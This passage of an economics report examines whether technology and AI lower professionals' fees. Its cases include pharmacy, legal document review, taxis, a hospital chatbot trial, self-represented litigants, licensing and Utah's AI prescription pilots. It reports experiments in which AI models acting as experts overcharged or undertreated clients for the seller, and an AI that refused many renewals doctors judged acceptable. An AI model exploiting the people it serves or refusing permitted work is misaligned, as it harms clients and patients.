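Pharmacists' pay held up anyway. Goldin and Katz, in *A Most Egalitarian Profession*, describe modern pharmacy as highly paid, with small differences in pay between pharmacists. They mainly study the pay gap between men and women. An NBER summary of their work, *Pharmacy and the Evolution of a Family-Friendly Occupation* (2013), reports that the typical woman in pharmacy earned 66% as much as the typical man in 1970 and 92% as much in 2010.

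Goldin and Katz explain this partly by technology. When customers depended on one particular pharmacist, who often owned the shop, pharmacists who worked very long hours earned much more per hour than those who worked part-time. Once any pharmacist could fill any customer's prescription, an hour of one pharmacist's time was worth about as much as another's, and part-timers no longer earned much less per hour. Chains and hospitals grew and independent pharmacies declined. Women who wanted flexible hours gained, while pharmacists who would once have owned a shop now worked for a company that kept the profits.

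Technology made it easier for one pharmacist to replace another, but the law still required a licensed pharmacist to dispense drugs, and Americans were taking more of them. After 2000, universities opened dozens of new pharmacy schools, which made it easier to enter the profession. Over the 2010s, pharmacists' median pay did not keep up with inflation. Other things also changed, including insurers' pressure on pharmacies' margins, but the timing suggests that the limited number of license holders had supported pay at least as much as the difficulty of the work had.

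Goldin and Katz studied pharmacists' earnings rather than the price of filling a prescription, so their account does not cover patients. For insured patients, the insurer or its agent negotiates that price with the pharmacy, so faster work by pharmacists does not lower it.

### Software that reads documents for lawyers

In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents. Once companies kept their records as email, a large case could require someone to read hundreds of thousands of documents. Law firms first gave this work to junior associates and later, under pressure from clients, to contract lawyers paid by the hour. From the late 2000s they could also use software. Experienced lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the program learns from their choices to rank the rest by likely relevance. In 2012 a federal judge in Manhattan approved the method,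 which removed much of the worry that courts would reject it.

In a hypothetical case with 500,000 documents, lawyers reading 50 an hour would need 10,000 hours. The client would pay $3 million at an associate's rate of $300 an hour, or $600,000 at $60 an hour for contract lawyers. If software costing $50,000 left only 100,000 documents to read, the bill with contract lawyers would fall to $170,000, including the software.

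A firm that bills associates by the hour would lose more than $2 million in revenue by adopting this software. But clients did not need their law firms to adopt it. A company that faces many lawsuits has its own lawyers, who know what a review should cost and can hire a specialist review company directly, leaving the law firm to argue the case. Several review companies compete for this work and quote a price per document or per gigabyte. Corporate clients therefore probably gained the most, although the volume of email grew so quickly that total spending does not show how much they saved.

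Automating document review did not obviously hurt law firms. Review was a modest part of the largest firms' work, and partners still handled strategy and negotiation. Junior lawyers lost a steady source of hours, and the contract lawyers who had already replaced many of them lost work too.

### Taxi drivers and the map

London taxi drivers still have to pass an exam, known as the Knowledge, on about 25,000 streets, and most candidates need several years to do it. Satellite navigation gave anyone with a phone that information. Autor's co-author Neil Thompson uses taxis as an example of automation that removes the expert part of a job. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, he says the result was a more standardized service, with lower wages and many more drivers.

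Ride-hailing companies such as Uber got around the licensing rules soon afterwards, but the two causes can be roughly separated in New York City. The city limited the number of yellow cabs to about 13,000 by requiring each to carry a medallion, a permit that owners could sell. The price of a medallion is close to a direct measure of economic rent because buyers pay only for the right to operate.

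Navigation devices were common by about 2008, but the price of New York taxi medallions kept rising, to more than $1 million in 2014. If the rent had come from scarce knowledge of the streets, medallions should have lost value as soon as the devices spread. Uber started in New York in 2011, and by 2018, with tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars on the road, medallions were selling for under $200,000. Reckless lending had inflated the price before the crash, so the fall overstates the damage Uber did. But the order of events fits a rent that came from restricted entry.

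Few drivers collected that rent. Many leased their cars by the shift from medallion owners, and some who had borrowed to buy a medallion went bankrupt. The passengers who gained from the new competition mostly got a car sooner and in places where yellow cabs seldom went. Uber sets both the fare and the driver's share of it, so its drivers have no price of their own to protect from cuts.

### What decided who gained

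| Episode | Could buyers shop on price? | Could newcomers enter? | Who set the price | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term life insurance | Yes, after 1996 | Many insurers already competed | Each insurer | Buyers |
| Tax software | Partly | Easily as a preparer, less so as a software maker | Software makers | Software makers and filers with simple returns |
| Home listings | Rarely | Yes | Local custom | Sellers who skipped the agent |
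| Pharmacy | Rarely | Only with a license | Insurers and chains | Chains and women pharmacists |
| Document review | Yes, if they were large companies | Yes | Competing review companies | Corporate clients |
| New York taxis before Uber | No | No | The city | Medallion owners |
| New York taxis after Uber | Yes | Yes | The ride-hailing company | Passengers and the company |

The amount of time that automation saved explains little of how far prices fell. Online listings took over the search for a house, a large part of the buyer's agent's job, but the agent's rate fell by only 0.3 percentage points in 25 years. Comparison sites saved insurance buyers some phone calls, and prices fell by 8% to 15% in two years.

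Seeing the price was not enough to lower commissions in the 15 states that required home buyers to sign agreements with their agents. Transparent prices seem to help when customers can act on them without being punished. Insurance buyers could take the cheapest quote without annoying anyone whose help they needed, but home sellers who offered a low commission depended on the agents who would lose by it.

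Easy entry lowered prices only where newcomers could compete on price. Uber drivers offered a cheaper or more convenient ride. New real estate agents charged the same commission as existing agents and competed for clients instead, so entry reduced agents' incomes without reducing their fees. The fall in agents' pay was therefore not evidence that clients had gained.

Who sets the price may be the most useful question, because it determines whether anyone has to pass on savings. Competing insurers had to, but prices set by custom, a city commission or an insurer's fee schedule change more slowly, which is also why faster cataract surgery does not automatically cost less. These seven cases cannot show which cause matters most because they differ in half a dozen ways, and economists studied some of them because the results were striking.

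Buyers may instead have gained where they could easily judge the product, an explanation that fits nearly as well. A term policy from one sound insurer is much like a policy from another, and a corporate legal department can check a sample of reviewed documents. Brown and Goolsbee's comparison with whole life insurance does not settle which explanation is right. Whole life prices did not fall, and the immediate reason was that the sites did not list those policies, but the sites left them out because they were too varied to compare. In this respect, professional advice is more like whole life than term life insurance.

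### Where these cases are a poor guide to AI

None of the earlier tools for customers advised them on what they needed. A comparison site could find the cheapest $250,000 policy but not work out whether the family needed $250,000 or $1 million, and Zillow did not advise people on whether to buy a house. Experts' advantage over clients, and their opportunities for overtreatment, lie largely in judging what the client needs. An AI tool that gives this advice could reduce rents that the Internet did not. Han (2026), in *AI-enabled consumers could challenge real estate commission norms*, reports that Alloy Advisors, a consulting firm, expects AI to lower commission rates. The firm puts the current commission on a $400,000 house at $23,000. Online listings only helped buyers find houses, though people had expected them to lower commissions too. An AI assistant could also draft the offer and warn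 the seller when an agent's advice to accept looks premature.

Mistakes in earlier tools came to light quickly. If a website quoted the wrong premium, the buyer found out when the insurer issued the policy. A client who follows bad AI advice on a contract may not find out for years, or ever, so the market can't sort good tools from bad in the same way. Tax software is the nearest precedent because it gives a kind of advice. Its customers have mostly stayed with a few familiar brands instead of choosing the cheapest adequate program, plausibly because they fear getting a return wrong.

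Dividing cases by who held the tool also no longer works. Insurance buyers had comparison sites and pharmacists had databases, but clients and professionals now use the same AI models, often in the same week and on the same document. This improves the client's alternative to hiring the expert and lowers the expert's costs. In the bargaining example, that combination gave the client the largest gain, but only because the AI tool was worth $4,000 to a client who used it alone.

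AI is also changing faster than any technology in these cases. Real estate agents have had 25 years to adapt to websites that still do roughly what they did at the start. A lawyer who is reassured by the agents' experience is assuming that AI will automate search but not advice.

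## Can clients with AI do without the expert, or check the advice?

An AI tool worth $4,000 to a client who uses it without an expert would push fees down, but the $4,000 was an assumption. Real clients may do badly without the expert, and they may not notice when the expert overcharges them. Researchers have studied both problems in a Chinese hospital, in American federal courts, and in experimental markets where they could record every price and every act of cheating. They have learned more about how clients and experts behave than about what experts charge.

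### A chatbot before the doctor's visit

In the summer of 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues ran a month-long experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026). Patients there book a specialist directly, with no family doctor to guide them, and get about nine minutes with the specialist. After booking online, some patients received a link to a chatbot, where they could describe their symptoms and ask questions before the appointment, which was usually a day away. Chen and colleagues registered their plan in advance, so they had less room to pick out flattering results afterwards.

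The researchers first randomly assigned 117 of the hospital's 179 outpatient doctors to a group whose patients might be offered the chatbot, and the other 62 to a group whose patients never would be. They then gave patients the chatbot link for a random half of the appointments booked with the 117 doctors. Within that group, patients with and without the link saw the same doctors, so the difference between them is the effect of offering the chatbot. Comparing patients without the link across the two groups of doctors shows whether doctors who see AI-prepared patients start to treat everyone differently.

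The main comparison covers 11,666 visits. Only 17.1% of the patients who got the link used the chatbot. Even so, among all patients offered it, the share who left with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%. The share whom doctors sent for a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. The share prescribed antibiotics fell by 1.5 points, and the share prescribed traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.2.

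If the link had no effect on patients who ignored it, its effect on those who used the chatbot was nearly six times as large, reducing prescriptions by about 27 percentage points and increasing tests by about 16. The users were younger than the rest and more often male and employed, so other patients might respond differently.

Total spending did not change measurably. At list prices, before insurance, the average visit included about 7 yuan (roughly a dollar) less medicine and about 6 yuan more testing, though the testing estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. These amounts exclude the consultation fee, so the trial cannot show whether informed patients pay less for advice.

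It is also a weak test of whether AI can stop profitable overtreatment. The hospital does not tie doctors' pay to drug sales and sells medicines without a markup, so doctors lost no income by prescribing less. Doctors who earned a commission on each prescription might have resisted more. Even without that incentive, patients' influence depended on the doctor. Prescriptions fell and tests rose mostly among doctors who said in a survey that they welcomed what patients learned elsewhere. Doctors who thought patients should strictly follow instructions changed much less.

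Chen and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot replaced the doctor for any patient. Patients who had the chatbot link kept their appointments as often as those who did not.

### Why the patients asked for tests

The chatbot's advice probably explains why prescriptions fell while tests rose. Patients mentioned medicines or tests in about a tenth of their messages, but the chatbot brought up medicines and tests each in nearly 60% of its replies. It attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but when it discussed tests, it recommended them without reservation 95% of the time.

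Chen and colleagues trace this to liability. Patients could blame a developer whose chatbot recommended a drug that harmed them, but an unnecessary test does the developer no harm. Other developers' models lean the same way. Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all six recommended tests far more freely than drugs. Depending on the model, 10% to 56% of drug mentions came without a caution. They take that spread as a sign that developers' choices, rather than medical evidence, determine how cautious a model is. Some of the spread comes from their method, though, which counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as unreserved recommendations.

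A cheap second opinion can therefore have a bias of its own. This one may have reduced unnecessary drug treatment while adding unnecessary tests. Chen and colleagues do not claim that patients ended up better off. Slightly fewer patients with the link returned within two weeks, but the difference is statistically marginal, and well-prepared patients may simply feel less need to come back.

Patients' trust in their doctors seems to have fallen. In a survey, 84.5% of patients with the link said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without it. Patients with the link were also slightly less satisfied with the visit. However, only 13% of patients answered the survey, and hospital records show that patients with the link bought their medicines and completed their tests as often as the others. Doctors tended to report that AI-prepared patients described their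 symptoms more clearly but were less willing to follow advice.

Patients without the link got the same treatment whether or not their doctor also saw patients who had it. When the experiment ended, the difference between the two groups of doctors disappeared immediately. In the 1990s, by contrast, life insurance buyers who never looked online benefited from other buyers' searches, because insurers could not tell who had compared quotes. A doctor decides patient by patient and often knows who has checked, since about 80% of the surveyed chatbot users said they had told the doctor.

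Doctors also had little reason to change their habits with all patients, because fewer than one in ten of their online patients had used the chatbot. They might change them if most patients used it. At the level of use in this trial, checking the advice benefited only the people who did it.

### Patients who already knew a lot

Economists studied informed patients long before chatbots, often by looking at the care doctors receive as patients. Chen and colleagues list several of these studies, and the results conflict. Johnson and Rehavi (2016) found that doctors giving birth were almost 10% less likely than comparable mothers to have a cesarean. The obstetrician's financial incentives strongly affected other mothers' chances of having one but hardly affected the doctors'. The argument that clients gain from AI depends on AI giving them this kind of protection.

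Other studies found much smaller effects. Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021) found that doctors did only slightly better than other patients at getting recommended care and avoiding wasteful care. Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw (2022) used the lotteries that once allocated places at Dutch medical schools. Parents whose child won a place, and so usually became a doctor, received much the same care as parents whose child lost. If a medical degree in the family makes so little difference, a chatbot may not make much either. The Sichuan trial may have found larger effects because its doctors prescribed something at almost nine visits in ten, which left a lot of prescribing to cut.

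An experiment by Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011), also in China, is the closest precedent. They sent pairs of actors with the same flu-like complaint to the same doctor. One actor in each pair asked a question that revealed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate. That actor was prescribed fewer antibiotics and had a lower drug bill, but received less courteous treatment from the doctor.

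None of these studies measured the price of the doctor's advice, but Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer (2017) came closer to measuring fees by having callers ask car repair shops for quotes. Women who seemed not to know the going price got higher quotes than men, but the gap vanished when callers named a price they expected to pay. Callers who named too high a price got higher quotes. So an AI tool that gives clients an accurate going rate could save them money, but an estimate that is too high could lead to higher quotes.

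Knowing what is wrong may help clients less than knowing what the fix should cost. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) ran a field experiment on repair prices in which customers could diagnose the fault themselves. According to Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, self-diagnosis did not improve the outcome for customers, but online ratings of the shops did.

### Suing without a lawyer

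American federal courts let people bring or defend a civil case without a lawyer, so a client with AI may legally do the whole job alone. Court statistics cover everyone who files, which makes them the best large-scale evidence on clients who go without the expert.

Zhang and colleagues measured the share of civil cases in 89 federal districts that had at least one self-represented party, excluding prisoner petitions. For almost two decades the share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. It was 11.6% in fiscal year 2022, which ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

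Prisoners can serve as a comparison group because they use the same courts as other litigants, but few can use a chatbot. A backlog or a change in how clerks record cases should affect both groups. Prisoners' rate of self-representation was above 90% for most of the period and fell slightly at the end. By 2025, self-representation among other litigants had risen by 6.6 points relative to prisoners. It was already rising relative to prisoners before ChatGPT, and allowing for that trend reduces the estimate to 5.7 points.

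Prisoners are an imperfect comparison because their rate of self-representation, already above 90%, has little room to rise. Zhang and colleagues partly deal with this by comparing odds instead of percentage points. After allowing for the earlier drift, the odds that a non-prisoner's case involved a self-represented party still rose by about 50% relative to prisoners' cases. Most of the increase came in 2025, when ChatGPT had more than ten times as many weekly users as in 2023.

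Self-representation rose most where plaintiffs have to write a complaint from scratch. The share of civil rights cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from an average of 26% before ChatGPT to 38% in 2025. The share rose from 11% to 21% in a mixed group of suits under other federal statutes, but by half a percentage point in intellectual property cases. It fell in Social Security appeals, where the law caps representatives' fees and most claimants have a representative. Filings did not increase in California's small-claims courts, where plaintiffs fill in a one-page form and lawyers generally may not appear.

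Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found the same rise in self-filing, from a long-run average of about 11% to 16.8%, and a similar pattern across types of case. Self-filing grew in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases and hardly at all in patent or securities fraud cases. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged AI-generated text in 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, and it wrongly flagged only one complaint from before ChatGPT.

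Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy cannot prove that AI is driving the increase, and they largely concede this. Everyone got access to the tools at about the same time, so Shah and Levy could compare the courts only with their own past. The comparison with prisoners and the concentration of the increase in suits that need drafting both strengthen the case that AI is the cause. But these numbers can also change for other reasons. Self-filed immigration cases, for example, jumped after 2022 mainly because the government was detaining more people, who then petitioned for release.

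### Why more lawsuits need not mean lower legal fees

Zhang and colleagues assume someone with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, file alone or give up. Suppose a lawyer charges $8,000 and wins 60% of cases, while people who file alone win 20% and put $2,000 worth of effort into the paperwork. Then people with claims worth less than $10,000 give up, those with claims above $15,000 hire the lawyer, and those in between file alone.

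If AI cuts the cost of the paperwork to $500, filing alone becomes the best choice for claims between $2,500 and $18,750. The lawyer loses the clients with claims between $15,000 and $18,750. But if claims of every size are equally common, two-thirds of the people who switch to filing alone would otherwise have given up their claims, so courts get many more cases while lawyers lose few clients.

The effect on fees is also small. Before AI, someone with a $50,000 claim would have paid a lawyer up to $22,000 rather than file alone. AI lowers that limit by only the $1,500 it saves on paperwork, to $20,500, because the lawyer's main value to this client is a better chance of winning. If AI also raised the chance of winning alone from 20% to 40%, the limit would drop to $10,500. AI's effect on lawyers' fees therefore depends much more on how well people do in court on their own than on how many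 of them file.

So far, clients who use AI in place of a lawyer have fared badly. Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented people's cases end, and Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that people without a lawyer still hardly ever win.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared self-represented plaintiffs' complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with those that did not. The complaints with signs of AI cited many more legal authorities and looked more professional, but they did not win more often, and courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. This does not show that AI makes complaints worse, because the plaintiffs who seemed to use it were more often filing for the first time, and some may have had weak claims that they would once have dropped. Cohen-Sasson also infers AI use from writing style,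 so the comparison group surely includes some people who used AI and edited the result.

Zhang and colleagues found that cases with lawyers grew 21% between 2022 and 2025, while self-represented cases grew 86%. But 2022 was a low year, and cases with lawyers in 2025 were 3% below their 2019 level. Cohen-Sasson found no clear evidence that self-representation was displacing lawyers. Household spending on legal services, adjusted for changes in legal prices, was 12% above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025, though most of that jump came in 2021. People were not buying less legal help, but these figures do not show whether they paid more or less per hour.

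Self-represented plaintiffs create legal bills for the people they sue. In the column *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, Strom (2026) reports that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that defends employers, counted 49% more self-filed employment suits in 2025 than in 2024. An employer has to answer even a hopeless complaint, usually through a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that filings, orders and other entries in the first six months of self-represented cases had reached about two and a half times their pre-AI volume by mid-2025. Higher legal fees for defendants may therefore offset some of the money that plaintiffs save by using AI.

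### Markets where researchers can see the cheating

In a real market, nobody knows how often experts cheat. Erlei could measure cheating because he assigned the clients their problems. He used the numerical market described earlier, with four experts, four clients and a solved problem worth 10. About 300 Americans played the experts and another 300 played the clients, for real money.

Erlei tried three sets of rules. With no rules, experts could undertreat, overtreat and overcharge. Under verifiability, they could charge only for the treatment they had provided. Under liability, they had to solve the client's problem but could still overcharge.

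Experts were more honest than the theory predicts. With no rules, only about 30% of them planned to cheat at least one client, and two-thirds of clients took the risk of going to an expert. Verifiability did not increase that share, but liability raised it to almost 80%.

Erlei then replaced the human experts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and told it to maximize the income of the person it worked for. It gave every client the cheap treatment unless the rules forbade it. With no rules, at most half of the clients went to an AI expert. The table shows how the total income of the four clients and four experts differed from their total income in the all-human market.

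| Rules | Clients' income with AI experts | Experts' income with AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 lower | 1.2 higher |
| Verifiability | 4.6 lower | 0.5 higher |
| Liability | 3.3 lower | 6.6 higher |

Under liability the AI solved every problem, so clients lost only through the price. It charged everyone 8, although competition among self-interested experts should have brought the price down to 5. A client who paid 8 kept 2, barely more than the 1.6 they would have had by staying out of the market. After Erlei showed the AI data from simulated markets between AI agents, it charged 6, and clients earned more than they had with human experts. In this market, how clients and experts split the gains depended on the price the AI happened to set.

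These AI experts worked for the seller, as a chatbot does when a law firm or insurer offers it to customers. The result is weak evidence about clients who consult an independent tool. But it matters to the argument that clients will gain by switching to AI services, because whoever runs the service sets its objective.

Erlei also let human experts choose whether to hand their decisions to the AI, and most did. In one version they could also choose its goal. The two most popular goals were maximizing the expert's income and maximizing the combined income of expert and client. With no other rules, when clients were told which goal each AI had, the share who went to an expert rose from 66% to 80%. Clients' average income rose from 1.7 to 2.9, and experts' income hardly changed.

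Experts did best when the AI was selfish and clients could not see that it was. They earned 1.9 on average, while clients earned 1.2, less than if they had stayed away. Experts in this position have no reason to disclose that the AI is selfish. The disclosures in the experiment were also always true, whereas a real client would need some way to check what a firm had instructed its software to do.

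### When both sides use AI

Erlei and Meub had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trade on both sides of the same market for 16 rounds and compared the results with an experiment on people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011).

| | Average price paid | Big problems undertreated | Client's income per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no rules | 5.4 | 73% | 1.2 |
| AI, no rules | 4.7 | Nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| People, verifiability | 5.2 | 53% | 2.2 |
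| AI, verifiability | 2.7 | 100% | 1.3 |

Under verifiability, the AI clients paid about half as much as people did but still ended up worse off, because the experts left every big problem unsolved. The AI clients chose by price without working out how the prices would affect the experts' choice of treatment. If an expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 5 for an expensive one that costs 6 to provide, the expert loses money on the expensive one and will avoid it. A careful client would see this in the price list, but the AI clients noticed only that both prices were low. In a market for credence goods, a falling fee does not by itself show that clients are gaining.

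The AI experts earned an average of 2.0 per round with no rules and 0.7 under verifiability. These figures are not comparable with the human experts' incomes, because the human experts also received 1.6 in any round without a client. Trade was far more concentrated with AI, where an expert who attracted any clients typically served three of the four, compared with one or two among people.

The AI experts' instructions mattered more than the rules. When Erlei and Meub told the experts to maximize the combined income of both sides, cheating almost disappeared and clients earned about 6 per round with no rules. But the experts set prices so low that they lost money, which no real firm could sustain. Newer models may respond to incentives better than GPT-5.1 did, whether they act for the expert or the client.

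Liability brought clients in more reliably than any other rule. GPT-5.1 agents with only one chance to trade mostly avoided experts, but all of them went to one when experts had to solve the problem. Human clients avoided Claude when it could cheat them, but went to it as often as to a human expert once it was liable. People who rely on a general-purpose chatbot have no such guarantee, and clients of licensed professionals have a weaker one, since they can sue for malpractice but must first discover the mistake and then prove it.

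## Does the law still require a licensed professional?

The law still requires a licensed professional for most of the work that clients would like to hand to AI. In late 2026, Americans need a licensed prescriber's approval for most strong medicines, and companies need a registered auditor to sign their accounts. People can represent themselves in court, and more of them now do so with AI, but with few exceptions only a lawyer can represent someone else. Utah, Arizona and England have opened small parts of this reserved work to newcomers, while other governments are adding restrictions.

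### The price of a signature

Lovén argues that the supply of license holders will hold prices up while the cost of producing advice collapses. But the price depends on how much licensed time each job still needs, because a license requirement limits how many people can sign but does little to limit how many signatures each of them can give.

Suppose a state has 1,000 licensed professionals who each sell 1,500 hours a year. A job takes five hours and costs $1,000, so together they do 300,000 jobs a year. AI then takes over the research and drafting at almost no cost. The professionals compete on price, and clients keep spending $300 million a year.

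| Licensed time still needed per job | Jobs per year | Price per job |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 300,000 | $1,000 |
| 4 hours | 375,000 | $800 |
| 1 hour | 1.5 million | $200 |
| 3 minutes | 30 million | $10 |

In every row the professionals earn $200 an hour. If clients want fewer than 30 million jobs, the price falls further, until some professionals leave. So reserving work for licensed professionals keeps the price up only to the extent that the law or the task keeps them busy. A court hearing keeps lawyers busy because they cannot attend it any faster. Signing a contract that AI drafted takes only as long as the signer chooses to spend reading it. A prescription is in between, depending on whether the law requires the prescriber to examine the patient.

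Licensed professionals earn much more if they don't compete on price. If the price stays at $1,000 and the job takes an hour, they earn $1,000 an hour. Regulators can also limit how many approvals each professional may sign. Some US states cap how many nurse practitioners one doctor may supervise, and a similar cap on AI approvals would protect doctors' fees.

### How much a license adds to pay

The median licensed American worker earns $25.00 an hour, compared with $18.80 for the median unlicensed worker, according to Brookings' *How occupational licensing matters for wages and careers*. Age and education explain much of that 33% gap. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, Kleiner and Krueger used a national survey to account for such differences and found that licensed workers earned about 14% more. In the version published in 2013, they put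 the premium at 18%.

Bae, Kleiner and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality*, say there is a consensus that licensed workers earn a premium. But the sociologist Beth Redbird followed occupations over several decades as states began to license them and found no rise in wages.

It is harder to tell whether the premium is economic rent. In the Cato Institute's *Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing*, Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner leave open whether licensed workers have used political influence to restrict supply or have earned reputations that clients value. Kleiner and Krueger found that government certification raised pay much less than licensing did, which favors the first explanation. Under certification, anyone can do the work but only people who pass the test can use the title, so clients get information about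 quality without anyone being shut out.

A later estimate by Kleiner and Evan Soltas is more favorable to licensing. They compared occupations that some states license and others don't. Consumers valued the licensed work more highly, which offset about 80% of the higher price they paid. Workers' higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of the training that the license required, which implies that newcomers to a licensed occupation don't earn a rent.

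None of this measures the rents of doctors or lawyers well, because every state licenses them and there are no unlicensed ones to compare them with. In their review of research on lawyer regulation, Stephen and Love (1998) report that Friedman and Kuznets estimated professionals' rents at 15% to 110% between 1929 and 1936. They add that reserving work for a profession doesn't produce a rent unless the profession can also limit how many people enter it. The American Medical Association did this more successfully than the American Bar Association. A 1995 study by Lueck, Olsen and Ransom found little evidence that licensing rules affected the price of legal services, although earlier studies had found that lawyers earned more in states that did not recognize other states' licenses.

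### What happened when the law let others in

US states have gradually let nurse practitioners do more without a doctor's supervision, at different times and to different degrees. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) used these differences to measure how the restrictions affected the price of well-child visits, which are routine check-ups for healthy children. Using insurance claims, they found that stricter rules raised the price by 3% to 16%.

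Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and physicians earned less, so part of physicians' pay had come from the restrictions on nurse practitioners. Kleiner and colleagues found no sign that quality or safety suffered, though they looked at check-ups for healthy children, which are about the easiest care for less-trained clinicians to provide. The effect on prices is also uncertain. The economist Kevin Stange used a national survey of households' medical spending and found that letting nurse practitioners prescribe hardly changed prices.

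The limited number of nurse practitioners probably reduced what patients gained when states gave these nurses more independence. *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market* found that employers then advertised more jobs for them and their earnings rose, but employment grew only mildly. Training more of them takes years, so some of the benefit went to those already qualified. Training time doesn't limit the supply of software in this way, so a law that let AI do the same work could lower prices much more.

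The other well-studied case is conveyancing, the legal work of transferring a house from seller to buyer. In England and Wales, only solicitors could do it for money until Parliament ended their monopoly in 1985. By 1987, a new profession, licensed conveyancers, was competing with solicitors in some areas.

Solicitors' conveyancing fees fell before competing conveyancers entered the market. *Competition in Conveyancing* (Domberger and Sherr, 1987) analyzed solicitors' fees on individual transactions between 1983 and 1985. Their follow-up, *The impact of competition on pricing and quality of legal services* (1989), found that fees had fallen and the work had become faster since solicitors were allowed to advertise and quote prices. The government announced its plan to end the solicitors' monopoly at about the same time as advertising began, so the study cannot cleanly separate the two causes.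 But solicitors surveyed in 1986 were cutting fees because they expected competition from conveyancers.

*Deregulation and price discrimination in the conveyancing market* (Stephen, Love and colleagues, 1993) reports a 1989 telephone survey of 27 local markets. Solicitors charged less where licensed conveyancers had set up, and were less likely to charge more for the same work on an expensive house. But in a second survey of the same places in 1992, both solicitors' and conveyancers' fees had risen faster where the two competed than solicitors' fees had elsewhere. Stephen and Love suggest that the threat of entry restrained solicitors more than actual entry did. Licensed conveyancers sell little besides conveyancing, so they have as much reason as solicitors to keep its fees high.

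Clients also had trouble comparing prices. Within two years of the change in advertising rules, 46% of English solicitors' firms had advertised recently, but only 2% had advertised the price of any service. By 1992 the figures were 59% and 4%.

Like conveyancers, AI companies might undercut professionals at first and later match their fees. They would find it harder to keep prices at that level, because a software firm, unlike a conveyancer, can serve the whole country at once and gains a lot by cutting its price when it has spare capacity.

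### Openings in legal services

Most US states forbid nonlawyers to own law firms or to give legal advice for money. Arizona dropped the ownership ban in 2021 and had licensed more than 100 firms with nonlawyer owners by 2025, including one that belongs to KPMG. Each of these firms must have a lawyer responsible for compliance, and lawyers still do the work that the law reserves for them. The change lets outside investors pay for AI and share the profits, so it may benefit firm owners more than clients. Arizona also licenses legal paraprofessionals, who can advise clients and appear in court without a lawyer in some family, debt and housing cases.

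In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court set up a supervised trial, due to run until 2027, in which approved companies can give legal advice through nonlawyers or software. The court has since made the trial harder to join.

England reserves much less legal work. Only six activities require authorization, including running a lawsuit on someone's behalf and speaking for them in court. Anyone may sell ordinary legal advice. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had approved Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. When it opened, it charged £2 for a polite reminder letter and £50 for filing a claim form.

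The regulator required Garfield to get the client's approval at each step and to stop its software from suggesting case law, which language models are prone to invent. Named solicitors are responsible for what the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance like any other law firm.

Garfield has a license and still charges only £50, which fits the table above better than Lovén's prediction. But the winner of a small claim in England usually cannot recover a solicitor's fee from the loser, so few businesses would have paid a solicitor to chase a £1,000 debt. Garfield mostly serves clients who would otherwise have written off the debt or filed the claim themselves, so other solicitors have little reason to cut their fees.

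### Utah's prescription trials

Medicine offers the most direct test of whether AI can do work reserved for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of AI Policy, created in 2024, can agree to suspend particular rules for a company's product for a limited time. It can do this only together with the agency that regulates the industry (Utah Office of AI Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). In January 2026 the state made such an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to safety and privacy terms (Mello 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*).

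A patient confirms their identity online, and the chatbot asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. Renewals cost $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore. Under the plan it describes, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then about 10% at random.

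That second stage had not begun by early November. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports that a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request, although the company had said in July that it expected to fully automate soon. Its 12-month agreement with the state ends in January 2027 unless they extend it.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarizes the results the state published for the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720. The reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of these cases and asked for more information in the rest. A second doctor approved most of those, leaving about 20 that neither doctor would have approved on the information the AI had gathered. The AI declined to renew the other 280, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in nearly 90 of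 them. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

These results are promising, but they don't meet the standard Utah set for Legion, another company, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with more than 98% of that AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's figure was 91%, or 97% counting the second doctor, although the two programs may not count disagreement in the same way.

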